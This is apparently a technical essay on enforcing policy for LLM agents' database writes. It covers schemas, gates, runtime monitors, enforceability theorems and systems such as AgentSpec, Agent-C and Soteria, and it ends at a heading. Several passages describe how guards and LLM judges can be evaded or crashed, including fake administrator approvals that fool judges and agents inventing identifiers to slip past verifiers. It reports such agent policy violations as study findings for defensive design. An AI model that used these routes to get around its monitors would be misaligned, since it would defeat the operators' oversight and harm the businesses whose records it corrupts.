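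Checking the result can also reveal that a write never happened. *Trustworthy Execution of Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that redesigns a cooling plate for a battery. The design program reports that it has saved the file, but the channels are still 1.5 mm wide. The proposed framework therefore compares the files before and after the call instead of accepting the program's report as proof. In the shop, the equivalent failure is a refund tool that returns "success" without adding a row.

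The five rules differ in the data a check needs.

| Rule | Condition before a refund of x | Data needed | Can a database constraint enforce it? | Can a later check find a violation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0 < x ≤ paid − refunded | The payment and all earlier refunds | Yes, if the order row holds a correct running total | Yes |
| R2 | The order exists. | The order table | Yes, with a foreign key | Yes |
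| R3 | At most 30 days have passed, or a manager has approved the refund. | The dates and the approval records | Partly, by requiring an approval number on late refunds | Yes, if the record keeps the times |
| R4 | The request is valid and has no refund yet. | A key for each damaged item | A unique key prevents a second refund. | Yes, and it can find missing refunds after a deadline |
| R5 | The owner asked for the refund. | The login session and the sources of the call's contents | No | Only if the record keeps the sources |

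The output format can't settle any of them.

### Why a well-formed call can still be wrong

Many providers can force a model's output to match a schema, a formal description of the permitted fields and types. The refund tool's schema might require a three-digit order number and a positive amount. This prevents malformed calls but not wrong amounts, because "812, €30" and "812, €80" both match.

A fixed schema cannot separate right calls from wrong ones, because it tests only the text of the call. A €30 refund on order 812 is right if the owner has reported a broken lamp and wrong if the owner has asked for a delivery date. The call is the same in both cases, so the schema either accepts both or rejects both. A developer could generate a new schema for each conversation with a €70 maximum, but the software would first have to look up the order and calculate the limit, which would make the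 schema a form of gate.

Yin Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, measured the difference with OrderBench, a set of 300 restaurant orders that each have one correct answer. With an enforced schema, four open models produced these results:

| Model | Valid format | Correct order | Accepted an order that should not go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 100% | 81.3% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 36.0% | 8.3% |
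| Qwen3 30B | 100% | 30.7% | 14.3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 100% | 2.0% | 41.7% |

When a customer wanted two vegan bowls, only one with avocado, Qwen3 ordered avocado in both. Gemma accepted satay noodles for a customer with a peanut allergy. The correctness test is strict enough to count an omitted default size as an error, and current frontier models would probably do much better. But the perfect format scores don't reflect the differences in the next column.

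Enforcing the schema can also turn visible errors into silent ones. Llama's share of valid outputs rose from 68.7% to 100%, but its share of correct orders rose only from 31.7% to 36.0%, an increase that could be due to chance. Most of the newly valid orders were still wrong, and a restaurant's software would no longer reject them as malformed. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) found the same shift in small models that filled in calendar entries, and notes that retrying after a format error does not fix a wrong answer in a valid format. The schema did reduce the share of unacceptable orders that Llama accepted, from 13.3% to 8.3%. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found that enforcing a schema on models that already produced valid calls changed their accuracy on a function-calling benchmark by 0.0 percentage points.

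### Rules in the database and rules in the application

Almost every database product can enforce R2 and the "at most one" half of R4. R1 is harder to enforce because it depends on a sum over several rows. In *When the Application Layer Is Disposable*, Kalumin and Deshpande (2026) write that the SQL standard has allowed general rules across rows and tables since 1992. Oracle 26ai is the only major system they know of that supports such rules, and it does so with significant limitations.

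Developers can work around this with a trigger that runs a query at every write, or by storing extra data that brings the relevant values together, such as the running total on the order row. Once the row holds both amounts, the single-row check "refunded ≤ paid" enforces R1, as long as a trigger updates the total whenever a refund row changes.

Many developers keep such rules in application code instead, as *Feral Concurrency Control* found in 67 open-source Rails applications. The Rails documentation recommended this because application-level rules work with any database, are easy to test and cannot be bypassed by end users.

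Bailis and colleagues worked out which rules are safe there by modeling two overlapping requests. They start from a valid state, apply two operations separately so that each passes the check, and merge the results. The rule "user numbers are positive" still holds after the merge, but "user numbers are unique" may not, because both operations can assign number 1 if it was free at the start. The figure of 86.9% safe checks applies to requests that only add records. For requests that delete records, 36.6% of the built-in checks were safe.

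The same test shows which of the shop's rules need help from the database. R1 fails, as the two simultaneous €40 refunds showed, and R4 fails because it is a uniqueness rule. R2 passes unless a clerk deletes order 812 while the assistant is refunding it.

In an experiment with many simultaneous requests, a uniqueness check in the application reduced duplicates about tenfold but still let through about 700. Serializable isolation should have prevented them, but databases often use a weaker setting by default, and the researchers found no application that had changed it. They concede that overlapping requests may be rare enough for many applications to get by with such checks.

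#### When a model writes the database command

Application rules protect only writes that go through the application, so a model that writes its own SQL commands bypasses them. Kalumin and Deshpande asked Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra to write commands for a database with six rules that its schema did not declare, such as a limit of five students per adviser. When the prompt didn't mention the rules either, unsurprisingly, none of the 60 commands checked anything.

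In another 60 trials, the prompt listed all six rules. In 40 of them, the model added a condition that made the command do nothing if it would break a rule. This protects the data from a single bad request, but the database reports no error. If the assistant tried to refund €80 this way, the table would stay correct, but the assistant might tell the customer that the money was coming. In 15 trials, the command checked the rules and raised an error if one would be broken, though often without protection against overlapping requests. Four commands had no check, and one answer was empty. Only one command used serializable isolation with retries. The researchers judged the commands by reading them, so they did not measure how often these weaknesses would corrupt a live database.

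### The airline study

The tools in a business system may belong to another company or be too old to change. Reddy and colleagues tested whether gates in front of such tools can make up for missing checks. They used τ²-bench's airline tasks, where 78% of the budget model's failures were silent.

Each gate is a function

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}.

It contains no language model and writes nothing. If it rejects a call, the tool doesn't run and the agent receives the reason, so it can try something else. The main test used four gates:

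- The cancellation gate checks the fare, the timing, the insurance and whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip.
- The baggage gate checks the price of extra bags and blocks forbidden removals.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The reading gate blocks a write to a record that the agent has not read in the current session.

GPT-4o mini served customers played by GPT-4.1 and attempted each of the 50 tasks five times. A trial counted as a success if the benchmark's evaluator accepted the database's final state.

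#### Success over repeated trials

An average success rate doesn't show whether an agent can repeat its successes. τ-bench therefore also estimates the probability that k independent trials of the same task all succeed. If c of n trials succeeded, the estimate for one task is

pass_k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. The benchmark then averages over all tasks. A task that succeeded in three of five trials contributes 3/5 = 0.6 to pass_1, 3/10 = 0.3 to pass_2 and 0 to pass_5.

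Without gates, GPT-4o mini's score fell from 29.6% for one trial to 8.0% for five, meaning only four of the 50 tasks succeeded every time. If every task had had the same 29.6% chance of success, the five-trial score would have been about 0.2%. The model therefore handled a few tasks reliably and the rest only sometimes or never.

#### What the gates changed

| Test | Without gates | With four gates |
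|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, one trial | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, all five trials | 8.0% | 26.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, one trial, replication | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2, one trial | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The replication ran every task 15 more times with new random seeds and found a gain of 12.3 points, compared with 12.4 originally. The GPT-5.2 result was not replicated, and the 95% interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points, so the true benefit could be close to zero.

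Most of the improvement came from tasks in which a gate rejected something. On those 26 tasks, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. With the gates, all 16 attempts at the task in which a customer lies to get a cancellation succeeded, because the cancellation gate checks the booking and doesn't use the customer's story.

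#### Single gates

Reddy and colleagues audited the gates by comparing each rejected call with the benchmark's correct solution. The audit also covered a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, that was not part of the main test.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct rejections | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 100% | Success fell |
| Reading before writing | 90 | 78% | Success rose |
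| Baggage | 42 | 5% | Success rose |
| Basic economy | 18 | 83% | Success rose |
| Passenger count | 9 | 100% | Success rose |

The cancellation gate produced nearly all the benefit, while the baggage gate mostly blocked legitimate work. All nine of the passenger gate's rejections were correct, but the changes after removing it were small and may be noise. A correct rejection also doesn't guarantee that the agent completes the task. In one task, a gate kept rejecting the agent's writes, the agent never found a permitted alternative, and all five trials failed. A company may still want a gate that never raises the success rate, because it can keep a failed task from leaving the database wrong.

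#### Where gates add little

The retail tools in τ²-bench already refuse many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 62.5% without gates and 57.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the drop came from a programming error that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, where bad calls generally return errors, a gate that checked whether the requested function existed rejected no calls in 200 tasks.

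The benefit depends heavily on how often the agent attempts forbidden actions. On eight airline tasks chosen for such attempts, the gain was 30.0 points, compared with 12.4. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, built their own gate from the same airline policy. It raised a 235-billion-parameter model's success rate from 39% to 54% but did not help a 35-billion-parameter model that rarely broke the policy.

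Even tools that enforce their own rules may leave gaps. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) measured the share of an agent's writes that broke the benchmark's written policies. Their gates reduced this share from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline tasks and from 30.8% to 6.9% in the retail tasks. The retail figure seems to conflict with Reddy and colleagues' finding, but the two teams checked different rules. Yu and colleagues' policies also require the customer's explicit confirmation, which a tool cannot check from an order row. The airline share without gates also depends on this rule, and falls from 66.3% to 36.8% if one confirmation may cover several writes.

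#### Does the gate help, or its message?

When a gate gives a reason for rejecting a call, the agent can use it in the next attempt. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that part of their gain may come from this information. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of blocking calls from that of explaining the rejection, using five Qwen models on τ²-bench. Without a gate, the agents executed at least 33 calls that the formal policy forbade, and with one they executed none. Task success was 72.7% without a gate, 68.9% with a gate that gave no reasons and 70.9% with a gate that named the broken rule and added a hint. The explanation was therefore not needed to stop forbidden calls, but it helped the agents recover after a rejection.

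Software can also work out a permitted call. In one of Sankar and colleagues' examples, an account has spent 60 units of a budget of 100, and the agent tries to spend another 70. A search finds 40 and proves that the policy allows it. The search found a permitted call for 88 of 252 recorded rejections caused by a wrong value. For order 812, it could change the refund from €80 to €70, but it should do so only if the customer is entitled to a smaller refund. If the broken item cost €30, a €70 refund would satisfy R1 but still be wrong.

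#### Mistakes in the gates

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand and tested them on the same tasks they wrote them for, so new tasks might reveal more wrong rejections. Yu and colleagues instead had a language model extract rules from the policy text, then checked the rules with ordinary code. Structural defects appeared in 37% of the candidate rules for the airline and 13% of those for the shop. One rule required the agent to authenticate the customer before any action, which also blocked the two tools that perform the authentication.

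Other rules look correct but block too much. Yu and colleagues found these by replaying recorded runs and counting how many calls from successful runs each rule would have rejected. One rule in a development test would have rejected 95.9% of those calls. A shop could replay last month's correct refunds the same way before switching on a new gate.

### When the gate fails or lacks a fact

Suppose the gate for R1 queries the payment provider for earlier refunds on order 812 and gets no response. The gate then can't calculate the €70 limit. It can allow the refund, reject it or delay it.

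| Policy | A proper refund of €30 | A refund of €80 |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-open: allow | The customer gets the money. | The shop pays and breaks R1. |
| Fail-closed: reject | The customer has to ask again. | The shop pays nothing. |
| Hold: wait for the fact | The customer gets the money later. | The gate rejects it once the provider answers. |

Reddy and colleagues designed their gates to fail open. If a gate crashes, the software logs the error and executes the call, so that bugs in the gates don't block legitimate work. This is reasonable in an experiment that measures task success, but it weakens the guarantee in a live shop. A forbidden refund goes through if the gate crashes, and an attacker could find a message that crashes it.

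To make evaluation fail closed, Sankar and colleagues treat an error as different from the answer "false", because otherwise a missing fact can cause an action to be permitted. For example, R4's gate might allow a refund if the statement "this lamp already has a refund" is false. If the lookup fails and the software records "false", the gate allows a second refund. LeanGuard admits a call only if every relevant part of the policy evaluates without an error.

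#### Keeping "unknown" as a separate result

Wang and colleagues' industrial framework gives each rule one of three results: satisfied, violated or unknown. Let V be the set of required rules that the proposed change violates, and U the set of required rules whose result is unknown. The decision is then:

1. If V contains a rule, reject the change.
2. If V is empty but U contains a rule, hold the change.
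3. If both are empty and the list of required checks is complete, allow it.

Suppose the approval records are unavailable on day 45. An €80 refund on order 812 breaks R1, so the gate rejects it immediately, even though it can't check R3. A €20 refund satisfies R1, but the gate holds it until it can look up the manager's approval. Without the last condition, a gate with no rules would detect no violations and allow everything.

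Holding protects the record at the expense of speed. If a decision needs n facts and each is missing with probability p, independently of the others, the share of proper changes that have to wait is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With four facts, this gives 3.9% for p = 1% and 59.0% for p = 20%. In Wang and colleagues' simulations, 5.0% and 55.5% of proper changes had to wait. When one failed service made several facts unavailable together, at most 22.0% had to wait at p = 20%. All of them could continue once the facts were available again.

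For comparison, the researchers treated "unknown" as a pass. The system allowed 2 of 200 dangerous changes when each fact was missing 1% of the time, and 48 when each was missing 20% of the time. With "unknown" kept separate, it allowed none. The team wrote both the rules and the test cases, so these figures show that the logic works as specified but don't measure how often it would fail in a factory. The logic also depends on correct inputs. In a test with real design software, an adapter reported a match although the record already contained a fact that contradicted it.

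Whether to hold or allow a write that the gate cannot check depends on the write. Suppose one in 50 unchecked refunds is bad and costs the shop €40 on average. Allowing them all costs €0.80 per refund, so holding them is better if the delay costs less than that. Customers can usually wait an hour for a refund, but an agent repairing a failed server may do more harm by waiting than by making an unchecked change. Wang and colleagues recommend blocking high-risk writes when a check fails, but logging low-risk reads and letting them continue.

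A held refund also needs a deadline, because otherwise the customer may never get the money, which would break the "at least one" half of R4. When the missing fact arrives, the gate has to recheck every rule against current data, since a clerk may have made another refund in the meantime.

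## Runtime monitoring and the limits of what it can enforce

Most gates check a write using only the call and the current database, but some rules also depend on what happened earlier in the conversation. Suppose the shop forbids refunds after the customer withdraws the request. A customer asks for a €30 refund on order 812, then writes "Forget it, I'll keep the lamp", but the assistant sends the refund anyway. The second message did not change the order row, so a gate that reads only that row would allow the refund.

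A monitor keeps a record of earlier events and uses it to check each new action. A single-call gate computes g(a, s), where a is the proposed action and s is the stored state. A monitor computes m(h, a, s), where h is the history. The record can be much shorter than the history. For example, the withdrawal rule needs only one yes-or-no entry per request. The airline gate that blocked writes to unread records was a monitor in this sense, because it had to keep a list of what the agent had read.

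A database can take over some of this memory. The running total on the order row is the sum of all earlier refunds, so a single-call gate can enforce R1. An audit uses the same history as a monitor, but only after the run has ended, so it can find the unwanted €30 refund but can't stop it.

### Safety properties

Computer scientists describe a policy as the set P of permitted action sequences. They let the sequences go on forever, since an agent has no fixed last step. A bad prefix is a finite beginning that no continuation can repair. A policy is a safety property if every forbidden sequence has one:

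for every x ∉ P there is an n such that x₁…xₙy ∉ P for every continuation y.

On order 812, a refund of €50 followed by one of €80 is a bad prefix for R1, because the total is €130 and no later refund can lower it. The "at most one" half of R4 is also a safety property, because paying more cannot undo a second refund for the same lamp. The "at least one" half is a safety property only if it has a deadline. Without one, the shop could still pay after any finite number of steps.

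The strictest form of R5 falls outside this scheme because it compares two runs with different notes, whereas P classifies single runs as permitted or forbidden. A monitor can still enforce a related rule about single runs, such as "no refund to an account number from a delivery note", if its record includes the source of each value.

### Monitors that halt and monitors that edit

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied monitors that watch a program and halt it when its next action would violate a policy. He proved that they can enforce only safety properties. If a policy is not a safety property, it forbids some sequence of actions even though every finite beginning of that sequence could still continue legally. A monitor must either let the forbidden sequence run or halt it at some point, which also cuts off a legal sequence that begins the same way.

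In *Edit Automata*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) gave monitors more options than halting the program. An edit automaton can also suppress a single action while the program continues, or insert an action of its own. They proved that such monitors can enforce some policies that are not safety properties.

Both results assume that the monitor can prevent any action it observes. Basin et al. (2012) refined Schneider's result for actions that a monitor can observe but not prevent, such as the passing of time. If R4 gives the shop ten days to pay a valid refund, ten days without a payment form a bad prefix, but no monitor can meet the deadline by blocking calls.

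### What a gate before irreversible actions can enforce

In July 2026, Ray, in *What Can Be Enforced?*, proved a similar result for agents whose tool calls cannot be undone. Ray's "gate" has a memory of the actions carried out so far, so it is a monitor placed in front of the tools. It also receives answers to a fixed set of factual questions, such as whether a recipient is on an approved list. It can allow a call, block it or substitute another. Ray requires two things of it:

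- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions carried out never form a bad prefix.
- Transparency: if all the proposed actions comply with the policy, the gate changes none of them.

Ray's theorem applies to every policy that permits at least one sequence. If the factual answers are correct, a gate can meet both requirements exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's memory is sufficient to distinguish good prefixes from bad ones.

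One direction of the proof builds a gate that tracks the history in its memory and blocks a call exactly when the call would create a bad prefix. Blocking is always sound because it adds no bad action. In the other direction, the decisions of a gate that meets both requirements already separate good prefixes from bad ones, so its memory must be sufficient. The policy must also be a safety property, for much the same reason as in Schneider's proof.

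Suppose a gate for order 812 cannot look up the total refunded and stores only the latest refund. It can't distinguish past refunds of €50 and €50 from past refunds of €20 and €50. A further €30 would bring the total to €130 in the first case and €100 in the second. The gate must give the same answer in both cases, so it either allows a violation of R1 or blocks a valid refund. Storing a running total for each order would solve this.

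Substitution can keep a task from failing by replacing a forbidden call with a permitted one, but it does not let a gate enforce any additional policies.

A richer memory makes the rules harder to check in advance. A developer may want to know whether a set of rules can ever block anything, since a rule that never applies is probably a mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this in general once the rules use two counters that can rise, fall and be tested for zero, because such counters can simulate any computation. A program can always answer it for a restricted language in which counters only rise and limits are fixed numbers. That language can express a daily spending cap per recipient and a ban on sending anything after the user revokes access.

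#### Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation

Ray uses this rule as an example of a policy that no such gate can enforce. After a payment, a confirmation may still come, so there is no bad prefix. When the assistant proposes the €30 refund on order 812, the gate has two options:

1. It allows the payment. If the assistant then crashes or never writes the email, the rule is broken, and there is no call left for the gate to block.
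2. It blocks the payment. It then also blocks the runs in which the assistant would have paid and confirmed, so it isn't transparent.

Staging makes the rule enforceable because it delays the payment. The software puts the refund in an outbox and releases it only when the assistant has also written the confirmation. In Ligatti and colleagues' terms, the software suppresses the payment and inserts it later. If the assistant never writes the confirmation, the customer receives no money and the rule holds. Enforcement also assumes that the release succeeds.

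Staging does not work if the email must include a transaction number that the provider issues only on payment. The shop could instead have ordinary code send a standard confirmation as soon as the provider reports success. That code inserts the missing action, which a gate that can only refuse calls cannot do.

### AgentSpec

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small language for writing monitoring rules, each with a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a money transfer triggers the rule, the check is whether the recipient is outside the user's family, and the enforcement is to ask the user before going ahead. For R3, the trigger would be a refund, the checks would be that the order is more than 30 days old and has no approval, and the enforcement would be to ask a manager.

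AgentSpec can ask a person, have the model reconsider, run a predefined action or stop the agent. It can also run a rule when the agent finishes, which a shop could use to send any missing confirmation, provided the agent finishes normally.

The researchers tested AgentSpec in three settings. Its delays were in the range of milliseconds.

| Setting | Without AgentSpec | With AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|
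| Risky programs from RedCode-Exec, in 25 categories | The agent runs whatever it writes. | It intercepts over 90% of unsafe runs. |
| Hazardous household tasks from SafeAgentBench | The agent completes up to 79%, depending on the hazard. | The agent completes none. |
| Safe household tasks from SafeAgentBench | The agent completes 58.6%. | The agent completes 54.3%. |
| Eight driving scenarios that lead to violations | The vehicle breaks traffic law or fails to finish. | The vehicle complies in every run. |

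These results depend on the checks, which are ordinary functions that a developer or a model writes. The researchers wrote most of them from the benchmarks' descriptions of the risks, which gave the rules an advantage that rules for an unfamiliar deployment would lack. Some checks were crude. One flagged any program that contacted an unapproved website and also produced output, without tracking whether the output came from that website. In the coding test, AgentSpec flagged 333 programs, and the researchers let 58 of them run after judging them harmless.

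Rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios.

### Agent-C

Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, has rules about the order of tool calls:

| Rule | Meaning | Example in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Before | A matching call must come earlier. | A late refund needs an earlier approval for the same order. |
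| After | A matching call must come later. | A confirmation must follow each refund. |
| Seq | Two calls must occur in a given order. | The run must contain a lookup and then a reply. |
| Forall | Every call to a tool must meet a condition. | Every refund must go to the original card. |
| Exists | At least one call must meet a condition. | The assistant must log the complaint at least once. |

The rules can also refer to stored data through read-only functions that the tools' developers supply. Agent-C checks a call while the model is generating it:

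1. The model generates the name of a tool and then its arguments.
2. Agent-C runs the read-only functions that the rules need for this call.
3. It adds the call to the record of earlier calls and translates the record and the rules into logical formulas.
4. A solver, Z3, determines whether any continuation of this record could satisfy the rules. If none could, the record has become a bad prefix.
5. In that case, Agent-C discards the call, makes the same choice less likely and lets the model generate another.

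This requires access to the model's token probabilities. With a model behind a provider's API, Agent-C must resend the whole prompt after each rejected call. On retail tasks with a small model, resending used 67% more output tokens and lowered the success rate from 42.1% to 36.5%.

An After rule shows the limit from Ray's theorem in practice. A refund without a confirmation passes the fourth step, since a confirmation could still follow. If the assistant tries to end the conversation before there is a confirmation, Agent-C ends the run with an error, but this does not reverse the refund.

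#### Results and assumptions

Kamath and colleagues tested agents on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, counting a task as successful only if the agent completed it and followed the policy. With Agent-C, the agents followed the policy in every run.

| Model and tasks | Policy followed without Agent-C | Success without Agent-C | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
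| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 38.0% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-32B, airline | 35.3% | 17.3% | 35.8% |

The gains for the two stronger models were small, but Agent-C made more difference when customers tried to get something the policy forbade. In 17 such retail tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request 29% of the time without Agent-C and never with it. In one task, the customer pressed the agent to send a refund to a payment account other than the one used for the purchase.

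Kamath and colleagues also proved that any tool call Agent-C returns keeps the record compliant. The proof assumes that no other process changes the stored data, so the shop would still need to run the check and the write in one transaction. The rules must also express the policy correctly. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules from the policy text, and the agent did as well with them as with hand-written ones.

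### Soteria

An agent can obey every rule up to a certain point and still have no permitted way to finish. *SOTERIA*, by He, Desai and colleagues (2026), addresses this by checking a complete plan before the agent calls any tool. For a refund on order 812, it would work as follows:

1. A model writes a plan in the form of a graph. Each state is a step, each arrow is a tool call, and conditions on the arrows determine which branch to take.
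2. A program verifier, Dafny, checks that every call meets the tool's requirements, that the plan has no dead ends, and that every path obeys the policy. If a path leads to a refund on day 45 without an approval, the verifier rejects the plan and names the broken rule.
3. The model repairs the plan, with up to eight retries. If no version passes completely, Soteria uses the best partly verified one.
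4. The agent carries out the task with the plan as a guide. Soteria removes branches that no longer apply as results come in.
5. A monitor checks each call against the history. If it blocks a call, the agent can look at the plan for a permitted next step.

The model can build its plan from a library of smaller, already verified plans, such as a standard procedure for cancellations. In one test, this raised the share of plans that passed verification from 38 of 60 to 65 of 68.

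A verified plan can include duties that a gate cannot enforce. For example, the verifier can require every path to a successful end to include a confirmation email after each payment. But the agent may depart from the plan or the email server may fail, so the proof doesn't guarantee that the email is sent. Soteria checks for unfinished duties when the task ends.

#### Results and assumptions

He and colleagues tested Soteria with four models on 207 tasks: 50 airline and 114 retail tasks from τ²-bench, and 43 tasks with files and documents from Toolathlon. Soteria had no policy violations with any model, and its average success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternatives. Success here means completing the task without a violation. These are the results for the strongest model, Claude Opus 4.6:

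| Tasks | Completed without guards, violations allowed | Success without guards | Success with the best other guard | Success with Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0% | 52.0% | 56.0% | 88.0% |
| Retail | 53.5% | 46.5% | 38.6% | 90.4% |
| Toolathlon | 30.2% | 11.6% | 9.3% | 18.6% |

The runtime monitor accounts for much of the improvement. On the airline tasks with Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate was 32% with an unverified plan. Verifying the plan left the rate unchanged, building it from smaller plans raised the rate to 38%, and adding the monitor raised it to 62%. Over the same steps, violations fell from 27 to 24, then 22, then zero. The researchers did not test the monitor without a plan, so its effect on its own is unknown.

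Soteria cost more in conversations because the model made a new plan each time the customer replied. With Claude Opus 4.6, an airline task cost $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it. On Toolathlon, which needs only one plan per task, Soteria lowered the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

The proofs assume that the tools behave as described and that plans contain no loops. If the refund tool adds €5 for postage and its description omits this, a verified plan can still break R1. Soteria compares each result with the tool's description and aborts if they disagree, but by then the provider may have paid. The researchers spent a few hours per benchmark on the rules, and corrected wrong rules and added missing ones while auditing the results. A count of zero violations therefore measures how well Soteria enforced the final set of rules.

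### Monitors that rely on a fallible judge

Ray's theorem assumes that the monitor receives correct facts. The withdrawal rule requires some component to recognise that "Forget it, I'll keep the lamp" withdraws the request. A language model can judge this, but it will sometimes be wrong. Such a judge usually gives each proposed write a score, and the monitor blocks the write if the score exceeds a threshold.

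Suppose the assistant proposes 10,000 writes, of which 10 are bad. The judge catches 95% of the bad ones and raises a false alarm for 2% of the good ones.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bad writes | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| 9,990 good writes | About 200 | About 9,790 |

Only about 4.5% of the blocked writes are bad, even though the judge's error rates seem low, because good writes are far more common than bad ones. Blocking is worthwhile if a bad write does more than about 21 times as much harm as wrongly blocking a good one (200/9.5 ≈ 21). The shop can reduce the harm from false alarms by sending the 209 or so blocked writes to a clerk instead of rejecting them.

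A stricter threshold catches more bad writes but also blocks more good ones. If it raises the share of bad writes caught to 99% and the false alarm rate to 10%, the monitor catches 0.4 more bad writes and blocks about 800 more good ones. Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, to show that this trade-off has a fixed limit. For a given share of misses, the lowest possible rate of false blocks comes from ranking writes by how many times more probable the evidence is for a bad write than for a good one. No wrapper or group of judges using the same information can do better. More information can help, such as the customer's full message instead of a summary.

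#### How well judges performed

Ray had 23 models judge 97 legitimate instructions and 35 attack instructions from AgentDojo. The judges saw only the instructions, without the context of a real tool call. To keep the expected miss rate at 5%, calibration set every judge to block everything. At a target of 10%, one of the better judges, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the legitimate instructions.

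Attackers can also influence a judge. When Ray added a short false claim that an administrator had approved the action, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. The calibrated miss rate therefore does not apply to an attacker who can write text that the judge reads.

In another test relevant to R5, Ray showed judges pairs of calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output. A model with 7 billion parameters rated the unauthorised call as riskier in about 97% of pairs, but one with 3 billion did so in only 56%. A good judge can therefore use information about origin if the software supplies it.

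### What happens after a block

A monitor's error rates on a fixed set of calls do not show how well it works in use, because blocking a call changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems with identical judges and identical behaviour when nothing is blocked. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. Because the systems differ only after a block, no amount of data from unguarded runs can distinguish them.

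Ray ran an agent on 949 tasks with and without monitors. The strictest monitor reduced successful attacks from 4.7% to 0.4%, but it blocked 78% of calls, and task success fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. A more lenient monitor blocked 12% of calls and left task success nearly unchanged, but the drop in successful attacks, from 4.7% to 3.2%, could be due to chance. In a second set of 389 tasks, 29 attacks succeeded only without the lenient monitor and 22 succeeded only with it.

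#### The Verifier Tax

In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) examined what agents do after a rejection. They ran two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, through 2,970 attempts at τ-bench tasks. In two of the three designs they tested, the same model also acted as a verifier, which could reject a proposed action and explain why. The verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden proposals, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of the tasks without breaking a rule.

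The agents rarely found a permitted alternative after a rejection. They also reached their goals by unsafe routes that the verifier did not recognise, most often by inventing an identifier they should have obtained from the customer or a lookup. The final database could then match the correct answer even though the agent had skipped the identity check. With the verifier, the agents used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens.

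The results are weaker evidence that verification reduces task success. GPT-OSS-20B completed 22.7% of airline tasks without a verifier and 23.3% with one that knew the policy, and none of these runs was free of violations. For GLM-4-9B, overall success fell from 28.7% to 25.3%, but success without violations rose from 0.7% to 4.7%. The main problem was that the agents could not do the tasks properly even without a verifier. The software also accepted the last proposal after three rejections in a row, although this happened in only 28 runs. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, notes that the finding rests on a single study and needs replication.

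#### Do safety and task success conflict?

Soteria's results led He and colleagues to conclude that agents need not trade usefulness for safety, which seems to contradict the Verifier Tax. But Soteria's monitor applies exact rules, while Sah and colleagues' verifier was a small model reading the policy. Some of Soteria's rules also require a value, such as a refund amount, to come from an earlier lookup. Such a rule would stop invented identifiers, and Sah and colleagues propose the same remedy. Soteria's agents also had a plan to return to after a block, and most used stronger models.

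The plan is probably not essential. Without one, Agent-C raised success in every comparison with unguarded agents, and so did the gates in the airline study. In both cases, blocking a forbidden call gave the agent a chance to find a permitted way to reach the same goal.

If no such route exists, or the agent can't find it, a block reduces the number of completed tasks. On Toolathlon, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 30.2% of tasks without guards and 18.6% with Soteria. Most of the unguarded completions involved a violation, so whether the drop is a loss depends on whether the operator would have accepted those completions.

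Exact rules help only when the stored facts are enough to answer the question. Zhang and colleagues tested a 235-billion-parameter model on projects whose steps could be finished, cancelled or waiting for other steps. Without step-by-step reasoning, the model handled 38% of the projects perfectly from the conversation alone, 55% with an accurate checklist, 84% when software also told it what to do at each turn, and 98% when a monitor blocked forbidden steps. With reasoning, the last two methods no longer differed significantly.

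On another benchmark, where the agent had to recognise from free text when a task was due, enforcing a model's judgement made a 35-billion-parameter agent perform worse than it did with only the conversation. For the shop, this favours using a strict monitor for the refund total and asking the customer when the judge only suspects that a message withdraws the request.

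## Writes that bypass the guard and rules nobody wrote down

The argument for containing a model with guards, instead of trusting it, has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every write to the authoritative state passes through the guard.
2. The guard stops every write that breaks one of its rules.
3. Every write the shop would not want breaks one of those rules.
4. Therefore, no unwanted write reaches the authoritative state, whatever the model does.

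Developers can test or prove that a guard enforces its rules, as Kamath and colleagues did for Agent-C. But no guard can establish by itself the first premise, that every write passes through it, because it receives no information about writes that take another path. Nor can it establish the third, that its rules match what the shop wants, because it can compare a write only with the rules it has.

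### Complete mediation

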